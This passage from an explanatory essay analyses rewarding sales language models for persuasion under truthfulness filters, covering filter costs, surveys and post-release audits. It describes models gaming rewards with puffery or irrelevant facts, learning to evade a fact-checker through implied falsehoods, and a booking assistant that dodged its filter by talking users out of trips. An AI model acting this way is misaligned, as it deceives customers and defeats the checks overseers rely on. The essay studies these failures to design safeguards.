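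A graded reward, based on the percentage of claims that were correct, lowered the model's score on a test of general answer quality from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the filter. Models trained on this reward had learned to add true but irrelevant facts, or to make general statements that were hard to get wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not reward persuasion, so a false claim would increase their model's reward less than it would a sales model's. Their filter would also be too lenient for advertising, because it rejected only claims that the documents contradicted. It would accept "Allergy specialists recommend it," since nothing in the purifier's file contradicts that claim. To match the substantiation rule, a filter has to reject any claim that the file doesn't support.

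Such a filter has several costs:

- **Honest drafts fail.** If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it rejects about 23% of honest pitches with five claims and 64% of those with 20. The model would learn to tell customers less.
- **Training may stall.** If every draft for a product fails, they all earn zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Starting with clean examples would make this less likely.
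- **Vague praise gets through.** In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model could earn an easy reward with very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was too weak. A sales model could do the same with puffery.
- **Some sales disappear.** How many depends on whether false claims persuade people better than true ones, which the existing experiments don't settle.

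### Can a model learn what the checker misses?

The calculations above assume that the checker's success rate stays the same, but training could lower it. Suppose a checker catches 90% of stated falsehoods and 30% of implied ones. If the model starts with equal numbers of each, the checker catches 60% overall. Implied falsehoods earn more than stated ones because the checker catches fewer of them, so training makes them more common. Once the model uses only implied falsehoods, the checker catches only 30%. The false draft in the table then earns an average of 0.56 under the filter, almost twice as much as the honest one.

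Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking assistant's false claims of success, and it began talking users out of their trips. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or lead it to evade the detector. They recommend a separate monitor that is not used in training.

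The results from Wei and colleagues are open to the same doubt, because one model both set the penalty during training and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. Some of the reported reduction could reflect misconduct that this model no longer detected. The human check of its verdicts doesn't rule this out, because it covered penalised models only at 100 training steps, and the reported reductions were measured at 200.

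One reply is to survey real people only after training. The company could show the finished model's pitches to one group and a plain list of facts to another, then ask both what they believe about the product. People are too slow and expensive to score every draft, but keeping their answers out of the reward also avoids training the model to game the survey. This protection weakens if the company keeps retraining until a version passes, so it should change the products and questions each time.

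Another option is to audit the model after release. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) tested programs that consumer protection agencies might use to find chatbots that recommend products nobody asked about. They generated 630 simulated conversations in which the chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unprompted or recommended nothing. GPT-4, given one example of each kind, classified 86.4% correctly. A much smaller program, which could run on a user's own device to protect privacy, classified 78.6% correctly.

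That accuracy is too low to prove anything about a single conversation. Suppose 2% of 10,000 real conversations contain an unprompted recommendation, and the program classifies 86% of them correctly, and 86% of the rest. It would correctly flag 172 conversations and wrongly flag 1,372, so only about one flag in nine would be right. An agency could still use it to decide which conversations to read first. But it would not catch the sponsored book chatbot, because its users had asked for a recommendation.

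Surveys and audits can reveal that a model has learned to evade its checker, but they don't remove the incentive to evade it. The company could remove that incentive by not rewarding persuasion at all, and instead training the model to explain the product accurately and clearly and let customers decide. The company would give up gains such as the 6.7% increase in click rate that Meta measured for AdLlama. This approach wouldn't guarantee honesty either. In the house task, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters hadn't been trained to sell houses, but its deception score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after ordinary instruction training.

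A company that wants to keep some of the gains could limit what the reward can change. For the purifier, people would write a short block of text with both pollen figures and the cost of filters, and the model could not alter it. The click reward would apply only to the wording around that block. The model could still learn to surround the facts with puffery, so the company would have to survey readers of the complete advertisement.
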